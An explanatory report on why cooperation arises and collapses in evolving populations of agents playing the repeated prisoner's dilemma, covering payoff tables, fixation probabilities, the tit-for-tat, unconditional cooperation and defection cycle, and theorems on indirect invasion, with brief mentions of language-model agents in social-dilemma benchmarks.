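# Why cooperation collapses in evolved populations of artificial agents

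## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and selection by payoff

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour changes in a population whose members play games against one another and leave copies of themselves according to their scores. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in the 1970s. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that the theory equates a game's payoff with reproductive fitness, so successful strategies spread without anyone having to reason about them. Computer programs can also play, score and leave copies, and researchers have simulated populations of them since the 1980s.

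Cooperation, one of the oldest subjects of these simulations, here means giving up some of one's own payoff so that another agent benefits. It often arises among agents that pursue only their own score, spreads through the population and then breaks down. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak described the best-known version of this cycle in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), where the population moves from constant defection to reciprocity, then to unconditional cooperation, and then back to defection.

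### The game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. Because T > R > P > S, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet two defectors each receive less than two cooperators would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds that R must exceed (T + S)/2 when the game is repeated, because otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating.

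Many papers use a special case called the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) adds c to every payoff to avoid negative values. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in its simulations. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point on every payoff, so its benefit-to-cost ratio is 3.

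Nothing in a single meeting protects a cooperator. Repetition can, because a partner can respond to defection in later rounds, a mechanism called direct reciprocity. However, the end of the game has to be uncertain. In a known last round, neither player has anything to lose by defecting, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Modellers therefore end the game at random. After each round, the same two players meet again with continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.75, the average is four rounds, although a quarter of all pairs stop after one.

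The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player's expected total is therefore π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + …, where πₙ is the payoff in round n. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, multiply this sum by (1 − δ) to put it on the scale of a single round. Two permanent cooperators then earn R each, and two permanent defectors earn P each, whatever the value of δ. In a donation game, the average payoff also measures cooperation exactly. With the numbers above, a population average of 3 means that everyone cooperates, 2 that half of all moves are cooperative, and 1 that nobody cooperates.

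### Four strategies and what they earn

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that fixes the next move for every possible history of play. Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) always cooperates and unconditional defection (ALLD) always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous when it won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs submitted by game theorists played 200-round matches.

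Suppose ALLD meets TFT at δ = 0.75. ALLD gets T in the first round, and then both players defect and get P in every later round. ALLD's normalised payoff is therefore (1 − δ)T + δP, or 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. TFT gets S in the first round and P afterwards, for a normalised payoff of 0.75. In every other pairing of the three strategies, each round has the same outcome, so each player's normalised payoff is T, R, P or S.

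| Payoff to the strategy in this column | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat (TFT) players earns 1.75, while they earn about 3. Among unconditional cooperators (ALLC), it earns 4, more than they do. TFT and ALLC players earn the same score against themselves and each other, so when no defector is present, payoffs do not distinguish an agent that would retaliate from one that never would.

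TFT's protection depends on how long the game is likely to last. With these payoffs, ALLD earns 4 − 3δ against TFT, which is less than 3 only if δ is above one third. For any donation game, the threshold is c/b.

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). It is a memory-one strategy, meaning that its next move depends only on the previous round. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) writes such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each result of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, both defected. In this notation, ALLC is (1, 1, 1, 1), ALLD is (0, 0, 0, 0), TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) and WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1).

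TFT and WSLS differ only after the player's own defection, which matters when agents make mistakes. If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. After the same mistake, two TFT players take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. However, WSLS cooperates with a permanent defector every second round. At δ = 0.75, ALLD earns about 2.71 against WSLS, which is more than the 1.75 it earns against TFT but still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

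### One generation of selection

García and van Veelen simulate a population of N agents, each with one strategy, and typically start with N copies of ALLD. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random. Each pair plays one repeated game of random length, and each agent receives a score. To fill each place in the next generation, the program copies an agent from the current one, and an agent's chance of being copied equals its share of all the points scored. Each new agent then has a small chance of a random change to its strategy, one in ten thousand in the runs they plot.

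The table shows how the copying step changes the population. In a population with 90% TFT and 10% ALLD, a TFT agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 2.775 points and a defector averages 1.675. Defectors make up 10% of the agents but earn about 6.3% of the points, so their expected share of the next generation falls to roughly 6.3%. If ALLC replaces TFT, defectors earn 13.2% of the points and their expected share grows.

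Biologists call this procedure the Wright-Fisher process, and computer scientists call it roulette-wheel selection. The Moran process, common in the mathematical literature, replaces one agent at a time. An agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Fitness in this process is often 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoff affects fitness.

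A third procedure dispenses with births and deaths. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed it under the name of pairwise comparison. Two agents come up at random, a focal agent and a role model. The focal agent adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(π_R − π_F)]),

where π_R is the role model's payoff, π_F is the focal agent's own, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the payoffs are irrelevant and the agent in effect tosses a coin. If the role model is one point ahead, the chance of imitation is about 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 10. At any finite β agents sometimes copy a strategy that does worse than their own. Only the difference between the payoffs counts here, so a constant added to all of them changes nothing. Under roulette-wheel selection the same constant would weaken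 selection, because it makes the agents' shares of the points more equal.

The same mathematics describes both genetic and cultural evolution in these models. Successful types may have more offspring, or agents may imitate those who do well. In the cultural case, mutation represents mistakes in imitation or deliberate exploration, as García and Traulsen (2012) point out in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

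### The chance that one mutant takes over

Most new strategies disappear within a few generations. The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the whole population. Traulsen and Hauert derive it for processes in which the number of mutants changes by at most one at a time. Let γⱼ be the probability that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1, divided by the probability that it rises from j to j + 1. The fixation probability of one mutant is then

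1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ), with n = N − 1.

A neutral mutant earns exactly what the residents earn, so its numbers are as likely to rise as to fall, every γ equals 1, and the formula gives 1/N. The same answer follows from ancestry. Without mutation, the whole population will eventually descend from one agent alive today, and if all agents do equally well, each is equally likely to be that ancestor. For example, a single ALLC mutant among tit-for-tat players in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over if no one makes mistakes. Neutral drift is the change in numbers that chance alone produces among equally successful strategies.

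Selection changes these odds sharply. Under pairwise comparison, γⱼ equals exp[−β(π_M − π_R)], where π_M is now the mutant's payoff and π_R the resident's. Suppose β times the payoff gap stays at 0.1 whatever the population's composition. A mutant that is ahead by this amount takes over a population of 100 about 9.5% of the time, while one that is behind by the same amount does so about five times in a million. In real games the gap changes with the population's composition, so the formula needs a separate γ for each number of mutants. Baek and colleagues put a single TFT player into a population of 99 permanent defectors and calculated a fixation probability of 0.013. A lone reciprocator has no advantage there, but two or more profit from meeting each other, which raises the fixation probability above the neutral 0.01.

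### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability

A fixation probability applies to one mutant and one resident at a time, while the stability concepts of game theory cover all possible mutants, usually in an infinitely large population. The notation π(A|B) means the payoff of strategy A against strategy B.

A strategy A is a Nash equilibrium if no alternative B earns more against A than A itself does, i.e. π(A|A) ≥ π(B|A) for every B. The equilibrium is strict if every alternative earns less. ALLC is not a Nash equilibrium, because ALLD earns 4 against it and ALLC earns only 3. TFT and ALLD are both Nash equilibria, but only ALLD is strict, because ALLC earns as much against TFT as TFT itself does.

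If a mutant B does as well against A as A does against itself, π(B|A) = π(A|A), B can spread by drift. Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy therefore requires that, in such a tie, A do better against B than B does against itself, π(A|B) > π(B|B). B then becomes less common once its copies begin to meet one another. Neutral stability requires only that A do at least as well, π(A|B) ≥ π(B|B). Among the three strategies in the table, tit-for-tat is neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable, because ALLC earns the same payoff as tit-for-tat against both tit-for-tat and ALLC.

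ALLD is evolutionarily stable within the table. TFT players lose ground to defectors unless they make up more than one sixth of all agents. But whether a strategy is stable always depends on which strategies are available. García and van Veelen mention suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it never cooperates, earns the same 1 point as everyone else and can drift in, so ALLD is no longer evolutionarily stable once this strategy is added to the list.

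### Payoff-selected cooperation, trained cooperation and robustness

Cooperation in all of these models is payoff-selected, meaning that it spreads only when it raises the cooperator's own score, with no separate reward for helping. Developers can also train an AI system with a signal that rewards cooperating or the welfare of others, which produces directly trained cooperation. It is not obvious which kind should last longer. Payoff-selected cooperation was profitable among the agents present when it spread. Directly trained cooperation may never have been profitable in any population, but it also may not need to be profitable to last.

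*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents built on large language models already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets, and argues that welfare in such systems depends on whether evolutionary pressure favours cooperative or aggressive behaviour. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, reports a case in which, as the population adapts, more cooperative models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o disappear and everyone's payoffs fall.

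Whether cooperation is "robust" depends on what it has to withstand. One test is continued selection, in which mutation and copying go on indefinitely and robustness is measured by how much of the time the population cooperates. Nowak counts a population as entering a cooperative state when its average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises above 0.9, and as leaving it when the payoff falls below 0.7, which lets him measure how long each cooperative period lasts. He writes that "cooperation is never fully stable", yet some of his large populations cooperate nearly all the time. Robustness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it is a property of a whole population under given conditions more than of any one strategy.

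Resistance to a particular invader is a narrower property. TFT resists ALLD at δ = 0.75 but cannot stop ALLC from spreading by drift. WSLS resists ALLD in an infinitely repeated donation game when the cost is below half the benefit, but not when it is above. Baek and colleagues call a resident strategy "evolutionary robust" if no available mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N. This standard is demanding, but it tests mutants one at a time, so a population can meet it and later be invaded by two mutants that arrive in succession.

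Cooperation may also have to persist after the pressure that produced it stops or changes. If selection and mutation both stop, the agents keep the strategies they have, so even unconditional cooperators go on cooperating with one another. If agents go on copying and mutating without regard to payoff, drift changes the strategies at random. A change in the game can turn selection against the cooperators. Tit-for-tat players that evolved at δ = 0.75 still earn 3 with one another if δ falls to 0.2, but a defector among them earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. For a trained system, the corresponding change is often further training. *Coopshift* (2026) measured cooperation at seven checkpoints along a language model's training path, and in single-round decisions the average cooperation rate rose by about 11 percentage points from one checkpoint to a later one, so training can also change the rate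 when the games stay the same.

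## The cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back

Each of the cycle's three steps has a different cause. TFT replaces ALLD when it becomes common enough by chance, ALLC replaces TFT by drift, and ALLD replaces ALLC because it earns more than ALLC. We can work out when each step can happen from the earlier payoff table, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.75.

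### From defection to tit-for-tat

A lone TFT player among defectors loses the first round of every game, so it earns 0.75 while the defectors earn about 1. TFT can recover this loss only when its players meet one another. If a share x of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD, TFT players average 3x + 0.75(1 − x) and defectors average 1.75x + (1 − x). TFT is ahead when 1.5x > 0.25, so when x > 1/6. Selection removes TFT below that share and ALLD above it.

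For any donation game, the threshold is (1 − δ)c / [δ(b − c)]. A TFT player loses to a defector only in the first round, so the threshold falls quickly as games get longer. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, it is 1/2 when games last two rounds on average, 1/6 for four rounds and 1/18 for ten.

Rare mutations introduce TFT players one at a time, so TFT has to reach the threshold by luck. This is not very difficult in a small population. Because agents do not play against themselves, the threshold is slightly above one sixth of the population, so TFT needs 3 agents in a population of 10, 18 in 100 and 168 in 1,000. Below the threshold, each TFT player is less likely than a defector to be copied, but a few lucky copying events in a row can still carry TFT past it.

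The fixation probability of a single TFT mutant among defectors falls sharply as the population grows. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, the formula gives 10.9% in a population of 10, slightly more than a neutral mutant's 10%. In a population of 100, the probability is about 0.5%, half the neutral value. In a population of 1,000, it is about one in 90 billion.

Weaker selection makes it easier for TFT to replace ALLD because payoffs then have less influence on who copies whom. At β = 0.1, a lone TFT player in a population of 100 takes over 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% under neutral drift. *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* applies the one-third law to this case. Under weak selection, the law holds that selection favours TFT replacing ALLD if TFT's break-even share is below one third. The limit is one third rather than one half because TFT has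 to survive the early stages, when it is rare and earns less than ALLD, before it can benefit from the later ones.

### From tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation

Once the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff, so an agent that has lost the ability to retaliate is as likely to be copied as one that still has it.

If each new agent has probability u of being an ALLC mutant, a population of N agents produces Nu such mutants per generation on average. Each has the neutral 1/N chance of taking over, so drift replaces TFT with ALLC about once every 1/u generations. This time doesn't depend on population size, because larger populations produce more mutants but each is less likely to take over. If u is one in ten thousand, the replacement takes about ten thousand generations in a population of 100 or of 10,000.

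The population's behaviour does not change as unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players. Whether 10% or 90% of the agents cooperate unconditionally, every round ends in mutual cooperation and the average payoff is 3. The difference would show only if a defector appeared. Cooperation later collapses because fewer agents retaliate, so defectors succeed with the same strategy that failed before.

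Drift is enough to produce this loss, but retaliation may also be a disadvantage. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a TFT player has to interpret its partner's last move, which may take energy or other resources, whereas an ALLC player does not. Even a small disadvantage can make an ALLC takeover several times as likely, because selection then favors the ALLC mutant.

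Errors have a similar effect, because they set off alternating defections between two TFT players but not between a TFT player and an ALLC player. In a very long game with rare errors, two TFT players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, so they average (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2 points with the payoffs used here. An ALLC player matched with a TFT player still earns close to 3. In a population without deliberate defectors, selection therefore actively favours agents that do not retaliate.

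### From unconditional cooperation to defection

Now suppose that everyone cooperates, with a share x of the agents playing ALLC and the rest playing TFT. A single defector earns 4 against each ALLC player and 1.75 against each TFT player, for an average of 4x + 1.75(1 − x). The cooperators earn about 3. The defector therefore earns more than the cooperators when 2.25x > 1.25, or when ALLC players make up more than five ninths of the population.

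In a donation game, the share of unconditional cooperators that a population can safely contain is at most 1 − c/(δb). Longer games make it much easier for TFT to replace defectors, but they raise this limit only a little, from 56% at four rounds to 63% at ten and 67% in an endless game.

The population can become vulnerable before ALLC takes over completely. In a population of 100, the descendants of one neutral ALLC mutant have a 1 in 56 chance (about 1.8%) of reaching 56 agents, compared with a 1% chance of reaching all 100.

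However, a defector that can invade will not necessarily take over. Defectors do best against ALLC players, but their presence gives TFT an advantage over ALLC, because TFT earns 0.75 against a defector and ALLC earns nothing. Let y be TFT's share of the population and z be ALLD's share. TFT's payoff minus the population average is then z(1.5y − 0.25). As long as there are defectors, TFT grows if it makes up more than one sixth of the population and shrinks if it makes up less, regardless of how the other agents are split between ALLC and ALLD.

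If a few defectors appear in a very large population of 70% ALLC and 30% TFT, they multiply at ALLC's expense until they make up nearly a fifth of all agents. By then TFT has grown as well, and the defectors die out, leaving roughly 68% TFT and 32% ALLC. This population is much better protected against defectors than before. If ALLC had started above five sixths, TFT would have been too rare to recover and the defectors would have taken over.

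Once ALLC has replaced TFT, defection returns quickly. A single defector takes over a population of 100 unconditional cooperators about 64% of the time at β = 1. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes the same sequence with generous tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy than TFT that sometimes cooperates after a defection. Generous players drift towards ALLC, and ALLD then invades.

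### The 2005 model

*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* combined these steps in a model of a finite population with mutation and selection. Its agents use only ALLD, TFT or ALLC. Each pair plays ten rounds with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, according to Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), who adopted the same setup in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*. A new agent keeps its parent's strategy with probability 1 − 2μ and switches to each of the other two with probability μ.

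The model also subtracts a complexity cost, k, once from a TFT player's total for the ten rounds, because TFT has to remember the partner's last move. This cost is usually written c, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the cost of cooperating. The population size N, the mutation rate μ and k are all adjustable.

Bladon and colleagues mostly used k = 0.8, which reduces each player's total from 30 to 29.2 when two TFT players meet. This reduction is less than 3%, but it nearly doubles the share that TFT needs to outperform ALLD, from 5.3% to 10.1%. ALLC can then also replace TFT without relying on drift.

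In simulations of the 2005 model, the population kept cycling even though always defect (ALLD) is the only strict Nash equilibrium. Its long-run average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat (TFT).

Cycles can also occur without randomness, in replicator equations. These describe infinitely large populations in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average. Toupo and colleagues report that the 2005 study found stable cycles in these equations for some combinations of cost and mutation rate. Their own analysis showed that mutation in a single direction, for example only from TFT to ALLC, can be enough to sustain a cycle. They found cycles for all six possible directions, always with the strategies in the same order. With a complexity cost but no mutation, ALLD took over permanently.

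Bladon and colleagues found that finite populations also oscillate under conditions where the equations predict a constant mixture of the three strategies. Random births and deaths keep pushing the population away from that mixture, and it spirals back toward it. With 12,000 agents, k = 0.8 and a mutation rate of 0.01, one oscillation lasted about 125 units of time, where one unit allows as many potential replacements as there are agents. The oscillations shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the population size N grows, but by their estimate can still be large with around 10,000 agents.

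### Time spent in each state

If mutations are very rare, a new mutant's descendants either disappear or take over before the next mutant arrives. The population then nearly always consists of a single strategy, and the cycle is a series of jumps between three uniform states. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives a formula for how much time the population spends in each state.

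Let ρ(A→B) be the probability that a single B mutant takes over a population of A. If all mutations are equally likely, the time spent at TFT is proportional to

ρ(ALLD→TFT)·ρ(ALLC→TFT) + ρ(ALLD→ALLC)·ρ(ALLC→TFT) + ρ(ALLC→ALLD)·ρ(ALLD→TFT).

Each product contains one transition out of ALLD and one out of ALLC, chosen so that both eventually lead to TFT. The sums for ALLD and ALLC have the same form. Dividing each sum by the total of all three gives the share of time the population spends at that strategy.

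When the population rarely moves against the direction of the cycle, the result is simpler. The times spent at ALLD, TFT and ALLC are then in the ratio

1/ρ(ALLD→TFT) : 1/ρ(TFT→ALLC) : 1/ρ(ALLC→ALLD).

The population spends most of its time in the state that is hardest to leave. Without errors or a complexity cost, a lone ALLC player takes over a TFT population with probability ρ(TFT→ALLC) = 1/N, the same as a neutral mutant. The population therefore spends more time at TFT than at ALLD if a lone TFT player among defectors has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over.

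The next table applies the full formula to the payoffs used above, with pairwise comparison, β = 1, no errors and no complexity cost.

| Population size | Average rounds per game | Time at ALLD | Time at TFT | Time at ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 66% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% |
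| 100,000 | 100 | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

ALLD is a strict equilibrium in every row, so any single mutant earns less than the defectors around it. But the difference can be small, and a minority of mutants can reverse it. In a game of 100 rounds, a lone TFT player earns only about 0.01 points per round less than the defectors. Two TFT players are enough to put the strategy ahead in a population of 100, and 52 in a population of 10,000.

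Population size has two opposing effects. In a larger population, each ALLC mutant has a smaller chance of replacing TFT, so the population stays at TFT longer, measured by the number of mutants that appear. But TFT also needs more agents to get ahead of ALLD. In the 100-round games, the first effect is stronger up to about 10,000 agents. With a million agents, TFT would need more than 5,000 agents to do as well as ALLD, and chance almost never produces that many.

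Fudenberg and Imhof proved the general result for a broad class of imitation rules. For any finite number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly all its time at ALLD. But a population of intermediate size spends nearly all its time at cooperative strategies if the game is long enough. Their model has no complexity cost and adds win-stay, lose-shift as a fourth strategy. If win-stay, lose-shift resists defectors, it accounts for about one third of the time at cooperative strategies and TFT for two thirds. Otherwise, TFT accounts for nearly all of it. They note that the 2005 paper stated a similar result without proof and that their method can be used to verify it.

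In the table's population of 10,000, cooperation prevails 98% of the time, even though every cooperative period eventually ends. On average, 10,000 ALLC mutants appear before one replaces TFT, but fewer than 200 TFT mutants appear before one replaces ALLD. ALLD replaces ALLC after only one or two mutants. A strategy's stability against a single mutant is therefore a poor predictor of how common it will be in the long run.

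This result is sensitive to anything that favours ALLC over TFT. With 100 agents and 100 rounds, a complexity cost of 0.1 points per round reduces the time at TFT from 89% to 32% and raises the time at ALLD from 9% to 63%. Errors can have the same effect. In Baek and colleagues' model, a lone TFT player had a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of 100, which would have favoured TFT if ALLC had been neutral. But their agents made mistakes, so a single ALLC mutant immediately had an advantage over TFT. The population soon left TFT, and it spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD.

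### What the model leaves out

The agents can choose from only three strategies. García and van Veelen describe simple strategies by their probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperated, and after the partner defected. If each probability must be 0 or 1, there are eight such strategies, and the 2005 model includes three of them. It excludes suspicious tit-for-tat, which can drift into a population of defectors. It also leaves out generous strategies and win-stay, lose-shift, which cope better with errors. García and Traulsen make an unbiased choice of strategies their first principle for such models, because a different list can change the outcome. The order of the cycle depends on the short list, but García and van Veelen's more general theorem shows that a longer list would not make any cooperative strategy permanently safe.

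The model also lets every agent meet every other agent. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* instead places the strategies on a grid, where agents play only against their neighbours and each site adopts the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. In its simulations without errors, ALLD spread briefly before TFT became the most common strategy, and most runs stopped changing within a few tens of iterations. On a grid, groups of TFT players can benefit from one another even when they are rare in the whole population, so the one-sixth threshold matters less.

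The formula for the time spent in each state assumes that mutations are extremely rare. Drift takes a number of generations comparable to the population size to replace one strategy with another, so in a large population several mutants may arrive before it finishes. The population then contains a mixture of strategies for much of the time. A few defectors may always be present, which would give TFT an advantage over ALLC that it lacks in a purely cooperative population.

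## Why no cooperative strategy is permanently safe

In the three-strategy model, cooperation collapses because tit-for-tat (TFT) players cannot stop unconditional cooperators from spreading. A more sophisticated strategy might avoid this, for example by remembering more rounds or by testing whether its partners still retaliate. Researchers have looked for one by letting very large sets of strategies evolve in simulations and by proving theorems about all possible strategies.

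### Early simulations with many strategies

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a computer to evolve strategies instead of asking people to submit them. Each strategy chose its move by looking up the last three rounds in a list. The list had 64 entries for the possible outcomes of three rounds and six more for the start of the game. Each strategy could therefore be written as a string of 70 letters, each C or D, which allowed 2⁷⁰ strings, or about 10²¹. Populations had only 20 agents, which played games of 151 rounds. The more successful agents left offspring that combined parts of two parents' strings, with occasional mutations.

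In forty runs of 50 generations each, the evolving agents played only against eight fixed programs from Axelrod's second tournament. Most populations evolved rules that closely resembled TFT, making the same choice 95% of the time. In eleven runs, however, the median agent did substantially better than TFT. These agents defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the partner's reply to work out whether they could exploit that partner. Cooperation could not go through a full cycle in this setup, because the eight opponents never changed and so never lost their ability to retaliate.

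Axelrod also ran ten simulations in which the 20 agents played one another. Cooperation fell at first because few agents in the random starting population responded to their partner's moves, and defecting against an unresponsive partner scores higher. After ten or twenty generations, agents that reciprocated began to benefit from meeting each other, and cooperation rose. García and van Veelen report that Axelrod's runs lasted 50 to 150 generations and list cycles among his findings, but Axelrod describes one fall and one recovery in a typical run.

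David Fogel's 1993 simulations used finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of internal states, each of which prescribes cooperation or defection. His automata had at most eight states, and each population had 100 agents. Most runs lasted 200 generations, and a few went up to 1,000. Cooperation arose from a starting population of defectors, but García and van Veelen point out that the runs were too short to check whether it would also collapse.

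Short runs can miss the loss of cooperation because it depends on drift, which is slow. A run that starts without cooperation also needs time to evolve it. Under the Wright-Fisher process, a neutral mutant that takes over a population of N agents needs about 2N generations on average to do so, or 200 generations in a population of 100, and a suitable mutant has to appear first. With one mutation per ten thousand new agents, TFT lasted about 10,000 generations in the three-strategy model before unconditional cooperators replaced it. If cooperative periods last that long on average, watching one for 200 generations gives a 2% chance of seeing it end, and watching for 1,000 generations gives a chance of about 10%. A higher mutation rate shortens the wait for a mutant but does not speed up drift.

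Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model ran for up to 90,000 generations. As Arthur describes it in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, every strategy played every other, successful strategies replicated and poor ones died out. Players occasionally made mistakes, and a mutation could lengthen a strategy's memory, which helped it interpret its opponents' moves. García and van Veelen report that cycles of cooperation and defection still appeared with memories of up to five moves. *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (1998) found long stable periods broken by sudden change in the same model, across a wide range of settings. The pattern disappeared without adaptation, which suggests that drift alone does not produce it.

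### Strategies that differ only in situations that never arise

Simulations can test only some strategies, and only for a limited time. García and van Veelen credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with showing in 1984 that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable.

The reason is that a strategy has to fix a move for every possible history of play, while two copies of the same deterministic strategy produce only one of those histories when they meet and make no mistakes. Let A be any such strategy, and let B make the same moves as A along that one history but differ from it somewhere else. A pair of A players, a pair of B players and a mixed pair will then all play the same game, so

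π(A|A) = π(B|A) = π(A|B) = π(B|B).

For A to be evolutionarily stable, the third payoff would have to be larger than the fourth. A mutant like B always exists, because the partner could have made the opposite move in any round and A must contain an instruction for that case. More memory does not help, since it only adds more histories that never occur.

Axelrod had argued that reciprocity is likely to evolve when individuals meet repeatedly, partly on the grounds that reciprocal strategies are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, can be evolutionarily stable. The disagreement was partly about definitions, since tit for tat (TFT) still meets the weaker requirement of being a Nash equilibrium.

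García and van Veelen note that the repeated game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, some of which cooperate fully. A neutral mutant can spread through a population playing one of these strategies without changing how the agents behave. Cooperation is at risk when a third strategy makes moves to which the original strategy and the mutant respond differently.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is an example that does not involve unconditional cooperation. With the same payoffs as before and δ = 0.75, it earns 3 points among TFT players, as they do, so its share of the population can grow by drift. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, cannot invade a pure TFT population because the two strategies take turns defecting and it earns only about 2.29. Against tit-for-two-tats it earns 3.25, because tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first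 defection and both players cooperate from then on. Once tit-for-two-tats has drifted above 74% of the population, a suspicious tit-for-tat mutant earns more than the residents.

Cooperation falls only slightly in this case. If tit-for-two-tats has completely replaced TFT, the suspicious players spread until they make up one sixth of the population, and about 94% of moves are still cooperative. However, TFT now earns less than both other strategies and cannot return while they keep these proportions.

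### A way out of every equilibrium

In *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, van Veelen examined how neutrally stable strategies fare under mutation and selection. No single mutant has an advantage against a neutrally stable strategy, but a neutral mutant can spread by drift and create an advantage for a second mutant. This is called an indirect invasion. A strategy would be safe only if no sequence of neutral mutants could give a later mutant an advantage, a property van Veelen named robustness against indirect invasions.

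García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proved that, in repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict, no equilibrium has this property if the continuation probability is large enough. A short argument illustrates the idea for deterministic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. Any equilibrium strategy A either cooperates with itself in some round or never does.

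Suppose first that two A players both cooperate in round t. The neutral mutant B plays like A, except that if the partner defects in round t, B carries on as though nothing had happened. Nobody defects in round t while the population consists of A and B, so B earns exactly what A earns. The second mutant also plays like A but defects in round t. Against B it gets T instead of R in that round and loses nothing later, so its normalised payoff is higher by

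(1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹(T − R).

This gain is positive for every δ between 0 and 1. The same defection brings no gain against A, because A is an equilibrium. The drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation is an extreme case, in which the neutral mutant leaves defections unpunished in every round instead of only one.

If two A players always defect against each other, the neutral mutant is suspicious tit-for-tat, which also defects among defectors but would return a partner's cooperation. García and van Veelen's example of a second mutant is cooperate-tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. A suspicious player defects against it in the first round, but both cooperate from the second round on. Its payoff is (1 − δ)S + δR, or 2.25, while the suspicious players earn 1 with one another. It has this advantage only if δ is larger than (P − S)/(R − S), which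 is one third here, so the theorem holds only if the game is long enough.

In a population of permanent defectors and suspicious tit-for-tat players, a single cooperate-tit-for-tat player is ahead once the suspicious players exceed about 26% of the population. Selection then removes the permanent defectors and leaves a population of five sixths cooperate-tit-for-tat and one sixth suspicious tit-for-tat, again with about 94% cooperation.

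The three-strategy model's result that large populations remain at defection almost permanently depends on leaving out suspicious tit-for-tat. In that model, TFT has to become common among defectors while selection acts against it, which almost never happens in a population of 1,000 if games last four rounds on average. Suspicious tit-for-tat, when available, can become common through drift. One suspicious mutant's descendants have roughly a 1 in 260 chance of reaching 26% of a population that size, and at that point selection favors even a single cooperative mutant.

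### Indirect invasions in simulated populations

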